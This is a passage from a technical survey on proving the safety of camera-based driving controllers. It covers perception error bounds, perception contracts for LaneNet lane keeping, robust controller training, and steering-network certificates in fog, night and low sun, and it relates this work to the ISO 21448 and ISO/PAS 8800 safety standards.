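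Global bounds for image networks were still difficult in 2026. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) posed 817 questions about networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. An earlier method settled 115, and their own splitting method settled another 204, leaving 61% open. For a traffic-sign network with 6,287 neurons, the two methods settled 42 of 117 questions, with up to two hours for each. Some of the open questions may concern false claims, so the share left open doesn't measure how loose the bounds are. Each image domain contained only images within 2 to 12 grey levels of one starting image, while the car-following bound had to cover a far wider range.

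### The larger part of the error has no proof

The nominal error of 0.0730 makes up 56% of the total and is only the worst value in a dataset. If the network's error on some undisturbed image outside the dataset were more than 0.0832, which is 14% above the worst known case, the sum could exceed the budget.

A large dataset limits how often this happens. Suppose it contained 100,000 images not used in training and drawn at random from those the car encounters. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in 100,000 new images have a larger error than the worst one in the dataset. At ten images a second, that still allows one such image every 55 minutes. A single bad frame would hardly matter, but neighbouring frames look alike, so bad frames tend to come in groups. If the 0.0730 comes from the training images, new images may well have larger errors.

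The limits on the model error have the same weakness, because Wang and colleagues obtained them from simulation runs. Yang and Rinard avoided the problem in their road scene by deriving the correct answer for every image from the scene's geometry.

An analyst could also add a safety margin to the nominal error. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) note in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that an error limit can always be made large enough to cover every perception error that occurs in use, but that this makes the analysis more conservative. They use more general vehicle models than the linear one here, and compute all starting states from which some sequence of permitted errors leads to failure. In the car-following system, the largest margin that fit within the published budget was 0.0102.

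### When the error grows with the deviation

The car-following proof uses the same error limit everywhere, but a camera network is often more accurate in situations that resemble its training data than in those that don't. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) uses a limit that grows with distance from the training data. The error in a new state is at most the error at a nearby training state plus a slope times the distance between the two. The paper estimates the slope by sampling densely around the training states and adding a margin.

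Under such a limit, a larger perception error lets the car drift further from familiar states, where the error may be larger still. The proof has to show that the car's corrections overcome this feedback.

A loop with a single number shows how this works. Let x be the car's deviation from where it should be, and suppose that the controller removes a tenth of the deviation it perceives at each step. If the perceived value is off by e, then

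x next = 0.9x + 0.1e

Suppose first that |e| never exceeds a fixed limit η. If |x| is at most η, then |x next| is at most 0.9η + 0.1η = η, so the interval from −η to η is an invariant set. If the car starts outside it, the excess of |x| over η shrinks by at least 10% per step. If η is twice as large as necessary, so is the proven bound on the deviation.

Now suppose that the error may grow with the deviation, so that |e| is at most η + g|x|. Then

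|x next| ≤ (0.9 + 0.1g)|x| + 0.1η

The deviation stops growing when the two sides balance, at |x| = η / (1 − g). For η = 0.05 m, this gives:

| g | The deviation settles within |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 m |
| 0.5 | 0.10 m |
| 0.75 | 0.20 m |
| 0.9 | 0.50 m |
| 0.95 | 1.00 m |
| 1 | no limit |

Suppose the true value of g is 0.5, so the car stays within 0.10 m. If the analyst can only prove that g is at most 0.9, the proven limit is 0.50 m. A bound on g that is 1.8 times too large therefore makes the limit on the car's position 5 times too large. If the analyst can only prove that g is at most 1, there is no guarantee, because the proven limit rises by 0.005 m at every step indefinitely, even though the car is as safe as before.

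Dean and colleagues require the general form of the condition that g is below 1. The limit on how far perception errors move the car, combined with the limit on how much that movement increases the errors, must shrink deviations. A constant bound such as 0.0568 does not grow as the car moves, so loosening it by 10% increases its contribution to the error by only 10%. But the constant has to cover the worst image in the whole input domain, including images of situations the car may never reach.

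### The motor example from the year before

Wang and colleagues had described the wider problem in their 2021 paper on bounding perception uncertainty. They distinguish checking safety over the next few seconds while the system runs from proving during design that it always stays safe. They also ask how much image disturbance a given system can tolerate, and how to design the network, the controller or both so that the proof succeeds. The 2021 paper offers a method for the short-term check, while the car-following study provides a proof for all time.

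The short-term check uses a sum of pushes like the one for the invariant set, but it starts from the current estimate and stops after a fixed number of steps. This gives a reachable set, which contains every state the system could reach in that time. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the check on an electric motor whose shaft speed and current must each stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller acts every 20 ms, and they looked 15 steps (0.3 s) ahead.

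All four controllers compared bring the undisturbed motor back to rest, but only three could be proved safe with estimation errors of up to 0.05. So the error budget depends on the controller, and an engineer may be able to make a failed proof succeed by changing the controller instead of the network.

For one of the safe controllers, they then varied the error limit between 0.02 and 0.15. The proof succeeded for limits up to 0.05 and failed at 0.1 and above. This threshold depends heavily on the starting point. The estimated speed and current both started at 0.45, so with an error of 0.1 the true starting values could have been 0.55, outside the safe range. The proof would have failed for any limit above 0.05 for the same reason, but a start closer to zero might have allowed a larger one.

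The motor example did not involve a camera. Wang and colleagues demonstrated their perception analysis separately, on the network that labels handwritten digits odd or even, and assumed that this network makes no error on undisturbed images. They did not combine the two parts because they lacked a suitable example and their method was not yet efficient enough. The largest bound for the digit network, 0.29 or 23% of its output range, would also have been too large for the motor's proof, which tolerated an error of only 5% of the motor's safe range.

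## Lane keeping with LaneNet, where the tolerable error is derived first

In the car-following proof, Wang and colleagues certified how wrong the network's estimate could be and compared that with what the controller could tolerate. For a network too large to certify, an analyst can take the lane lines as given, first work out which wrong estimates the controller can tolerate in each situation, and then test whether the network stays within those limits. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) does this for LaneNet, an openly available lane-detection network. The 2022 version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues), changes the main safety requirement and adds closed-loop tests.

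### The car and its lane detector

The car is a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, in the Gazebo robot simulator. It drives at a constant 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) on a straight road with 4 m lanes. LaneNet receives colour images of 512 × 256 pixels, or 393,216 values, about 13 times as many as DAVE receives. It marks the pixels that belong to lane lines. Ordinary software then fits a curve to each line, converts the view to a bird's-eye view and computes the car's distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between its heading and the lane.

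A standard steering rule, the Stanley controller, turns these into an angle for the front wheels:

δ = ψ + arctan(0.45 · d / 2.8), limited to ±35 degrees

The first term turns the wheels parallel to the lane, and the second points them back towards the centre. The car counts as safe while the midpoint of its front axle is within 2 m of the lane centre. This is lenient, because at 2 m half the car is over the line.

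### Which wrong estimates the controller can absorb

To prove that the car stays in its lane, Hsieh and colleagues define a tracking error, which is zero when the car is where it should be and grows as it strays. If no permitted estimate can make the tracking error grow from one 0.1 s step to the next, a car that starts near the centre never reaches the lane line.

The simplest tracking error is the distance from the centre, |d|. The published constants determine how much heading error is tolerable under this measure. If the estimate of d is correct, the controller points the front wheels towards the centre at an angle of arctan(0.45 · d / 2.8) to the lane. An error in ψ rotates the wheels by the same amount, so the axle starts moving away from the centre once the heading error exceeds that angle.

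| Distance from lane centre | Largest tolerable heading error |
|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 10.9° |
| 0.6 m | 5.5° |
| 0.3 m | 2.8° |
| 0.1 m | 0.9° |
| 0 m | 0° |

In the car-following proof, the tolerable error was the same in every state. Here it depends on the car's position, and it is zero at the centre of the lane, even though the car is safest there, because any heading error would increase the car's distance from the centre and violate the requirement.

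### One allowed set for each region of states

Hsieh and colleagues consider distances up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees either way. They divide these states into 40, 80 or 160 cells. In the 80-cell version, each cell covers 0.3 m by 3 degrees.

For each cell, the method first fits a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's average estimate from the true state. This accounts for steady bias. If LaneNet tends to report 0.8 m when the car is 0.9 m off-centre, the allowed set is centred on 0.8 m.

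A solver then looks for the estimate closest to that average that would let the tracking error grow from some state in the cell. The distance between the two, minus a small allowance for the solver's inaccuracy, is the radius of a circle around the average in the plane of d and ψ. Every estimate inside the circle is safe. If the average estimate is unsafe, the cell gets an empty set.

The solver needs only the equations for the controller and the car, so LaneNet's size doesn't affect it. Solving all 160 cells took 18 to 23 minutes, compared with about 15 hours for Yang and Rinard's proof on 32 × 32 images. Hsieh and colleagues also inserted the sets into C code for the controller and the car. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs for all permitted inputs, confirmed that the requirement still held. This check guards against differences between the equations and the code, such as the special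 arctangent function that programmers use to avoid dividing by zero.

The circles are conservative, so an estimate outside one may be harmless. At 1.2 m from the centre, a heading error of 11 degrees matters only if it turns the wheels outwards, but a circle excludes errors of that size in both directions.

### How often LaneNet stays inside

To measure agreement, Hsieh and colleagues ran LaneNet on at least 300 simulated images per cell and calculated the share of estimates that fell inside the allowed circle, which they call the precision. The images show roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn.

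They present the results as colour maps and give no overall average. With 160 cells, several cells exceed 90%. Others score close to zero, and the choice of tracking error largely determines where they are:

| Requirement | Where LaneNet's estimates mostly fall outside |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre, \|d\|, must not grow | A band along the lane centre, at every heading |
| Correct steering angle, \|ψ + arctan(0.45 · d / 2.8)\|, must not grow | A band of states in which the car already points back to the centre at the intended angle |
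| Combined size of d and ψ, √(d² + ψ²), must not grow | A spot where the car is both centred and aligned |

In each case the failures cluster where the tracking error is near zero. Almost no perception error is tolerable there, so the failures don't necessarily mean the network is less accurate in those states. Hsieh and colleagues consider this gap unimportant because a centred, aligned car is in no danger. But a car that drives well spends most of its time near the centre, so the proof needs another argument for those states.

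The 2022 version uses a looser requirement. The tracking error may grow, provided that √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, stays at or below 1.27. The gap around the centre disappears, but this is little evidence about LaneNet. Within the headings covered, the front axle can move sideways by at most about 0.21 m in one step, so from any distance up to 1 m, no estimate, even a random one, can break the looser requirement in a single step. The estimates matter only further out, where the map still has two corners with low precision. In these corners, the car is far from the centre and pointing further away.

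Smaller cells raise the precision for any of these requirements, because a linear formula fits LaneNet's behaviour better over a small range and a circle no longer has to be safe for the worst state of a large cell. Testing only on two-lane roads also raises the precision, because LaneNet's estimates then vary less. Lighting wasn't tested separately, so the maps don't show how much dawn contributes to the errors.

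Hsieh and colleagues also ran 50 simulations of 3 s each, replacing LaneNet's output with random points from the allowed sets of the coarsest version. The average tracking error was close to that with LaneNet. However, random points are a weak test of the worst case, which would require the most harmful point at every step.

### A proof about the controller and a sample of the network

Later work from the same group calls such a collection of allowed sets a perception contract. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, a contract assigns a set M(x) of permitted estimates to each true state x and has to meet two conditions:

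- **Conformance:** the network's estimate lies in M(x) for every state in the safe set and every environment considered.
- **Correctness:** whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, the car's next state is still in the safe set.

Hsieh and colleagues prove correctness but check conformance only by sampling. They therefore have a tolerable error for each cell but no certified bound on LaneNet's error to compare it with.

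They defend this choice by arguing that it is easy to state that a car must stay between the lines, while nobody can define a lane in pixel values. They also expect proofs about the network alone to be too pessimistic, because those proofs must cover adversarial images. On a real drive, successive images change smoothly and the car can recover from an occasional wrong estimate.

This is a good reason to start with the controller but a weaker reason to trust a sample, because rare images cause many of the dangerous errors and a random sample contains few of them. Even if the estimates from all 300 images in a cell fall inside the circle, the formula Hsieh and colleagues use guarantees, with 90% confidence, only that at least 93.8% of all such images would give estimates inside it. At ten images a second, the remaining 6.2% would allow one estimate outside the circle every 1.6 s on average.

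The figure also applies only to images drawn the same way as the sample. Hsieh and colleagues sampled evenly from all the states in a cell and all the simulated environments, none of which included fog or rain. They warn against reading the precision as the probability that the car is safe.

### Training a controller that expects errors

As in the motor example, a different controller can increase the tolerable error. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) trains a controller to account for the known weaknesses of the perception system.

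The first step is to collect pairs of perceived and true states and fit a Gaussian process to them, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty. For each perceived state, the model returns an ellipse (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) that should contain the true state with 95% probability.

They then train two small neural networks together. One is the controller. The other computes a barrier function h, which should be positive inside the lane and negative outside. For every true state in the ellipse, the controller's command has to satisfy

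rate of change of h ≥ −0.1 · h

The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a car that starts inside the lane never reaches the edge. If training can't meet this condition for some perceived state, the ellipse there is probably too large, and the algorithm collects more examples nearby. A rough estimate is enough in the middle of the lane, so most of the extra examples come from places where accuracy matters.

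Sun and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in the CARLA simulator, with a different lane detector. The car had to stay in a corridor extending 3.5 m on either side of the centre. They started it in states from which it would leave the corridor within a second if the controller did nothing. A controller trained to treat the perceived state as the true state left the corridor in 61% of the 10 s runs. They report that their method learned controllers that kept the car inside, and that it needed fewer extra examples when they chose them deliberately than when they sampled evenly.

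The method does not fully justify the word "certifiably" in the title. The 95% applies to each state separately, and Sun and colleagues say that a guarantee for a whole drive needs further theory. If each image has a 5% chance of error, the chances sum to 100% after 20 images. The theorem also requires the barrier condition to hold everywhere, but the training checks it only at 320,000 sampled points in each round.

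### Using a contract while the car drives

A contract specifies which estimates are acceptable for a given true state, but a moving car has only the estimate. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract by computing the preimage of each estimate, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the real one. If the camera-based estimate of the gap to the car ahead is 20 m and the preimage runs from 14 to 23 m, the controller brakes as it would for 14 m.

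They prove that this keeps the car safe under two main conditions. The preimage must always contain the true state, and any command that is safe in a more dangerous state must also be safe in a less dangerous one. The second condition suits braking, since braking that is hard enough for a 14 m gap is also hard enough for a 20 m gap. It is doubtful for steering, because if the preimage includes states on both sides of the lane, a command that steers a car at the left edge back toward the center could push a car on the right out of its lane. Miao and colleagues chose their measure of danger by trial and error to satisfy this condition.

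The preimages were learned from 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, recorded during three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. The test car in CARLA had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a car ahead, using LaneNet and the object detector YOLO. Three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather gave 54 scenarios.

| Perception | Safe in clear weather | Safe in fog and rain |
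|---|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 9 of 9 | 45 of 45 |
| LaneNet and YOLO | 9 of 9 | 0 of 45 |
| LaneNet and YOLO with correction | 9 of 9 | 33 of 45 |

The second row shows the danger of sampling only in good conditions, since testing these networks in clear weather would have found no failures. But Miao and colleagues chose the five bad-weather settings to be extreme, so the row doesn't show how often ordinary rain causes a crash.

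With the correction, the car took 2.8% longer on average to finish than with true values, so it didn't become safe just by driving very slowly. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the preimage. On separate test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The controller also made a large difference. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with pure pursuit (which steers towards a point on the path ahead), three with a version of the Stanley controller, and none with a simpler geometric rule. All three controllers used the same networks and learned preimages, so some controllers evidently tolerate a gap in conformance better than others.

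### From an output limit back to the sensor

A contract limits the network's output. To set a requirement for the camera, an engineer must also find the largest image disturbance that keeps the output within that limit. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) compute a limit on the disturbance for classifiers. They propose that the network's designers state how much sensor error the network can tolerate, and that the sensor's designers guarantee the error will stay below that amount.

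The size of a disturbance is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. A mixed-integer program finds the smallest disturbance that disrupts a decision. The result is global because the program considers every input for which the network is sufficiently confident, meaning that the network rates its chosen class at least α times as probable as every other class.

One example is a highway driving game in which a network reads a grid of sensor values and decides whether to change lane, accelerate or slow down. Each version of the network has 70 hidden neurons. Dividing the total tolerated error by the number of inputs gives an error limit for each sensor value that is safe even if all of them are off at once.

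| Inputs | Required confidence α | Tolerated total change | Per input | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.0 | 11.35 | 0.38 | 7 min |
| 30 | 78 | 69.91 | 2.33 | 1.4 min |
| 45 | 13.5 | 7.62 | 0.17 | 2 min |
| 60 | 2.3 | 0.81 | 0.013 | 37 min |

The rows can't be used to rank the networks, because they use different confidence levels and don't all concern the same decision. They also show how much the requirement depends on α. On an even smaller network with 15 hidden neurons, raising α from 1.1 to 1.7 raised the tolerated change from 0.15 to 1.27. A sensor that meets the higher figure protects only decisions the network made with fairly high confidence.

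The guarantee is also weaker than it first appears, because in these experiments Cheng and colleagues count a decision as disrupted only when at least two other classes become as probable as the original one. A smaller disturbance may already change the network's first choice from "slow down" to "accelerate".

For a steering angle or a distance, bisection can find the largest disturbance that can be certified as safe. Cheng and colleagues mention this kind of search as an alternative to their method. The analyst fixes the largest acceptable output deviation, then tests a disturbance size halfway between one known to be safe and one assumed to be too large. If the certified bound on the deviation is acceptable, the tested size becomes the new safe value. Otherwise, it becomes the new upper end. Each test halves the range, so ten tests shrink it to about a thousandth of its original width.

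On the toy network from the earlier sections, suppose the output may deviate by at most 0.1 from its value at a = b = 0. The exact worst-case deviation is 1.25 times the disturbance, so the true tolerance is 0.08. Interval analysis gives a looser bound of 1.5 times the disturbance. A search between 0 and 0.16 using this bound rejects 0.08, accepts 0.04 and 0.06, rejects 0.07 and settles near 0.067. The loose bound therefore makes the camera requirement stricter than necessary, with a tolerance 17% below the true one.

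Neurify's checks on DAVE are a coarse version of this search, with an output limit of 30 degrees. But a camera requirement has to hold for every image the car will see, including the one with the smallest tolerable error. Ten local results can only give an upper bound on that error.

Even a tolerance of two grey levels on every image would be hard for a camera to meet. If the noise in each pixel value is independent and Gaussian, the largest error among DAVE's 30,000 values is typically about four standard deviations. To keep that error below two levels in a typical frame, the camera's noise would need a standard deviation of about half a grey level.

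## Steering networks in fog, at night and in low sun

Fog and darkness change pixel values by far more than two grey levels, so proofs about them need a different kind of disturbance set. In a September 2026 preprint, Ghalan and colleagues built such sets from pairs of simulated images and used them to bound the steering of four networks in fog, at night and in low sun. They also had the networks drive in those conditions, so each proof can be compared with what the car did.

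A simulated Tesla Model 3 drove on two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway loop and a 2.3 km lap of an urban arterial with tighter bends. It held a constant 8.94 m/s (20 mph), even on the highway. A network steered it using a single front camera and issued five commands a second. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear images only and another on a mixture of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The highway networks have 5,152 ReLUs (clear-trained) and 15,456 (mixed-trained), and the arterial networks have 50,944 (clear-trained) and 101,888 (mixed-trained). The largest is about ten times the size of DAVE.

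Each network learned to imitate a larger one with about 107,000 ReLUs, which had learned from a conventional path-following controller. Ghalan and colleagues made the small networks wide, with only five layers, because deeper networks with the same number of neurons had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

### A straight line from clear to fog

Each disturbance set consists of the blends between a clear image (s = 0) and the same view in full-strength fog, night or low sun (s = 1). Both images must come from exactly the same camera pose, or their difference would include a change of viewpoint as well as the weather. Ghalan and colleagues therefore rejected ACDC, a dataset that pairs real bad-weather images with clear views of the same places, because the two views come from separate drives. They also left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that two fixed images can't represent.

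On the arterial, low sun changes the image more than fog or night does, because the surrounding terrain puts the whole road in shadow and there is no artificial light. At night the car's headlights come on and brighten about a quarter of the pixels, while the rest get even darker.

A pixel-wise set large enough to include night would be useless, partly because most of its images look like static. It would also contain realistic images of roads with different lane lines. Suppose a white lane line has a brightness of 0.8 by day and 0.2 at night, on a scale from 0 to 1. The set then has to allow changes of 0.6, which is enough to hide the line in a daytime image and draw a new one elsewhere on the grey asphalt. A good network has to steer differently when the lane lines are in a different place, so its worst-case deviation is large, and even a perfectly tight bound would not show how well it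 steers at night.

Other researchers had already described image changes by a few meaningful numbers. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presented a framework for checking image classifiers against such changes, which it calls semantic. According to *OccRob* (2023), the framework encodes the change itself as a neural network and works for brightness, contrast and rotation. This network takes the number that controls the change, such as an angle, and produces the altered image. Together with the classifier, it forms one longer network with very few inputs that can vary, which an ordinary verifier can process.

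A blend needs only one added layer, with s as its single input, the difference between the two images as its weights, and the clear image as its constant term. Ghalan and colleagues adopted this approach from Mohapatra and colleagues but took the two end images from the simulator instead of a formula for the change.

The first attempt used a formula, Koschmieder's model of fog, in which each point in the scene fades towards the colour of the fog and distant points fade more. The model reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well (R² = 0.848), but the network reacted far more strongly to the model's fog than to CARLA's. Formulas for night images failed in the same way.

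A blend avoids this problem at full strength, where it equals the rendered image, but the images in between are not physical fog. Suppose full-strength fog in Koschmieder's model hides 19% of the contrast of a nearby stretch of road and 96% of a distant one. Fog half as dense hides 10% and 80%. A blend matches the nearby stretch at s = 0.53 and the distant one at s = 0.83, so no single value of s reproduces the thinner fog. A proof that covers every blend may therefore not cover any real fog of intermediate density.

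### How 0.668 m becomes 0.84 degrees

The car has 0.668 m of room on each side of the lane and a wheelbase of 3.005 m. Ghalan and colleagues assume that a steering error persists for 1.85 s before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. The drift formula then gives the largest constant error that fits:

d = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees

The networks express steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, the car's steering limit, so the tolerance is 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120.

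This angle is at the road wheels. With a steering ratio of 15, it corresponds to 12.6 degrees at the steering wheel, a little under half of the 30 degrees that Neurify allowed on DAVE. The tolerance is this large because the speed is low. At 25 m/s, with everything else unchanged, it would be 0.11 degrees.

Ghalan and colleagues fitted the 1.85 s to the steering bias at which highway laps began to leave the lane, then used it unchanged on the arterial. They report that the highway verdicts stay the same over a range of times in which the longest is 1.7 times the shortest. The tolerance depends on the square of the time, so it changes by a factor of about 2.9 over that range, and the highway verdicts therefore don't depend on an exact fit.

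### Sixteen parts per pose

The verifier checks the pose at every eighth steering command, which gives 133 poses about 14 m apart on the arterial. At each pose, CROWN bounds how far the steering can move from the network's output on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues average these deviations over the lap. The strength s can differ between poses, and a network passes if no combination of strengths can push the average beyond 0.0120 in either direction.

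They split the range of s into 16 parts at every pose because, with four parts, one bound had been 1.07 times the tolerance. α-CROWN took far longer but tightened the bounds very little.

Splitting works so well because s is the only free number. As s increases, the input to a first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once and the neuron needs a triangle in at most one part. Going from four parts to 16 leaves about a quarter as many triangles in an average part, each about a quarter as tall, which cuts the looseness from the first layer by a factor of roughly 16.

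Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of 133 poses make 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive or sample. But running the network on only 10 × 133 = 1,330 images would identify the worst one. The lap average is a sum with one term per pose, so the worst combination uses the worst strength at each pose. The proof's advantage, as with the brightness checks on DAVE, is that it also covers the strengths between the sampled ones.

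### Where proofs and drives agree

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table leaves out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition. A car further than 0.668 m from the lane centre is out of its lane.

| Road | Network | Condition | Largest distance from lane centre | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear-trained | fog | 0.40 m | certified |
| Highway | clear-trained | night | left the lane | not certified |
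| Highway | clear-trained | low sun | left the lane | not certified |
| Highway | mixed-trained | fog | 0.11 m | certified |
| Highway | mixed-trained | night | 0.26 m | certified |
| Highway | mixed-trained | low sun | 0.16 m | certified |
| Arterial | clear-trained | fog | left the lane | not certified |
| Arterial | clear-trained | night | left the lane | not certified |
| Arterial | clear-trained | low sun | left the lane | not certified |
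| Arterial | mixed-trained | fog | 0.59 m | not certified |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | night | 0.30 m | not certified |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | low sun | 0.67 m | certified |

The proof and the drive gave the same result in all six highway cases and in four of the six arterial cases. Some cases failed by a wide margin. For the clear-trained network at night on the arterial, the bound was 13 times the tolerance, or an average bias of about 11 degrees.

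The agreement is less impressive than it looks from the count. Ghalan and colleagues started verifying a mixed-trained network only after it had stayed in its lane in every condition, so they knew the drive results in those six cases in advance. The six clear-trained cases test prediction better, and the proof was right in all of them, including the highway network in fog, the only one that could handle a condition missing from its training. But half of these cases come from the highway, where the researchers had also fitted the 1.85 s.

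A wrong certificate would be the most dangerous mistake, but no certified network left its lane. However, four of the five certificates went to networks already known to drive cleanly in the condition they were certified for, so only the fifth, for the clear-trained highway network in fog, could have been wrong.

### Two clean drives without a certificate

On the arterial, the mixed-trained network stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the proof certified neither case. Ghalan and colleagues found a strength of fog or darkness for each pose at which the network's actual steering averages 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and −1.210 times at night, where the minus sign means a bias to the other side. Because the network produces these outputs, no valid proof could certify either case, however tight its bounds.

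The car drove cleanly because the simulator applies one fog strength to the whole road, and no single strength takes the average beyond the tolerance. The disturbance set also includes fog that vanishes at one pose and returns at full strength 14 m further on. Real fog is patchy, so some variation along the road is realistic, but the worst profile uses whichever strength at each pose pushes the car furthest to the same side. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring poses would make the set more realistic.

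Both refusals also depend on the fitted time of 1.85 s. At 1.68 s, the tolerance would be 21% larger and neither profile would exceed it. At 1.5 s, which is about the driver reaction time that Ghalan and colleagues cite in support of their value, the tolerance would be 52% larger. The arterial verdicts are therefore much more sensitive to this choice than the highway verdicts.

The only certificate on the arterial is just as puzzling. It covers low sun, when the car came within a few millimetres of the edge of its lane, but not night, when the same network kept the car within 0.30 m of the centre.

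Part of the explanation is that the bound limits the deviation from the network's own clear-weather steering, which may itself be wrong. In clear weather this network already strayed up to 0.40 m from the centre, or 59% of the available room, yet the tolerance is calculated as if the disturbance could use all of it. If the room had to cover both the clear-weather error and the deviation, 0.27 m would remain for the disturbance, and the tolerance would fall from 0.84 to about 0.34 degrees. This calculation is cautious, since the two errors needn't be largest at the same place.

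Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the roads themselves. Smaller networks had even wider bounds in fog, and using the highway's image resolution on the arterial didn't help. They also trained 16 more mixed-trained networks for the arterial, with eight random starting points at each of two widths. In 83 laps, none passed a stricter driving test, and every network that reached the fog laps failed there. The arterial has longer straights but tighter bends than the highway, with a smallest radius of 22 to 27 m compared with 45 to 63 m. With only two roads, the study can't show which of these features matters.

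### The peaks at intermediate strength

The clear-trained network on the arterial shows why a check at full strength alone isn't enough. In two of the three conditions, its average steering bias is largest somewhere between clear and full strength:

| Condition | Bias at full strength | Largest bias at any single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 × tolerance | 1.01 × tolerance, at s = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 × tolerance | 1.87 × tolerance, at s = 0.60 |

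The car left its lane on every lap in both cases, yet a bound computed only at full strength would have certified both. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases.

The laps don't support this explanation, because the car left the lane at full strength, where its average bias was within the tolerance. Nobody drove it at s = 0.41 or s = 0.60. The clear-trained highway network in low sun shows the same mismatch. Its average goes beyond the tolerance only when the strength varies along the road, but the car left its lane at constant full strength. In at least three of the five cases in which the car left its lane, the lap average at the strength it drove would have predicted a clean drive.

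The intermediate peaks are still real features of the networks, and checking only the two ends of the range would miss them. It isn't known whether they endanger the car, especially since a blend at s = 0.41 isn't physical fog. Rendering thinner fog and driving through it would show whether they do, and Ghalan and colleagues intend to drive at intermediate strengths.

### What a lap average leaves out

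Ghalan and colleagues first tried limiting the error in the worst single frame. This limit rejected networks that drive cleanly and ranked two of the cases in the wrong order, which no choice of threshold can correct. A short error does little harm at this speed. If the wheels are 5 degrees off for one 0.2 s step, the car moves about 5 cm sideways and turns by 3 degrees, and the next few commands can correct that.

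The lap average errs in the opposite direction. On the arterial, a certificate limits the sum of the deviations to one side to 133 × 0.0120 = 1.6. Turning the wheels from straight ahead to the steering limit is a deviation of 1, so the wheels could turn fully to one side at one pose and use only 63% of the allowance. The allowance would also permit a bias of 8.4 degrees at each of 13 consecutive poses, which is about 21 s of driving. If nothing corrected such a bias, the car would cross the line in about 0.6 s.

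The average also depends on the length of the lap, so adding several kilometres of easy, straight road would make it easier to certify a network that steers badly in one bend.

When errors are averaged at a single disturbance strength, those to the left in one bend can offset those to the right in another. This may be why the average looked harmless in cases where the car left its lane. Cancellation affects the certified bound less, because the proof allows every pose to take the strength s = 0, at which its deviation is zero. The worst combination therefore sets s to zero wherever the disturbance would push the car in the opposite direction, so nothing cancels.

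A better compromise would be to limit the effect of the deviations over a moving window of about 1.85 s instead of over the whole lap. The present poses are 1.6 s apart, so each window would contain only one or two of them. The analyst would need to compute a bound at every steering command, or about nine per window. This is eight times as many bounds as now, which seems feasible because a case currently takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

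The deviations in a window would also need different weights, because an early error has more time to move the car. Over nine steps, an error in the first step shifts the car 17 times as far as the same error in the last. The limit would have to allow for the car's offset and heading when it enters the window.

Even then, the criterion would need an assumption about how the network corrects its own errors, or the window might again reject networks that drive cleanly. An analyst who made that assumption would also need images from poses to the left and right of the normal path, to show the road as it looks after the car has drifted.

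### What the safety standards ask for

Ghalan and colleagues present their bounds as possible evidence for a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. The standards for such arguments largely leave the developer to set and defend a limit on steering or perception error.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance, even when nothing has broken. The 2021 draft lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes. A network that steers badly in fog is an example. The draft also defines an acceptance criterion, which can be a physical quantity that marks the point where behaviour becomes hazardous. In one example, a developer compares an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with a gust of side wind that drivers can demonstrably handle.

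The 0.668 m of room could serve as an acceptance criterion in this sense. The lap average is harder to defend because it doesn't limit how far the car moves at any one place. The draft also treats known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. A bound over all blends helps with untested strengths of a known condition, but it can't be used to find a condition nobody thought to render.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to machine learning. According to its August 2024 draft, the uses of AI in vehicles are too varied for detailed product requirements, so the document concentrates on principles that each project can use to build its own argument.

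*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example of this for a network that detects stop signs. The system must locate each sign within 1.2 m of its true position, and the network must maintain its performance over stated levels of rain, fog, glare and light. The 1.2 m limit is measured from the sign's true position, so a developer with a bound relative to the network's own clear-weather output would have to add the nominal error to it, as Wang and colleagues did for their car-following system.

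For fog, Hawkins uses the method from *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which checks classifiers against natural changes such as blur. The selected network keeps the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze strength of 0.5. This shows how performance changes with haze strength, but mean average precision doesn't bound the error on any single image.

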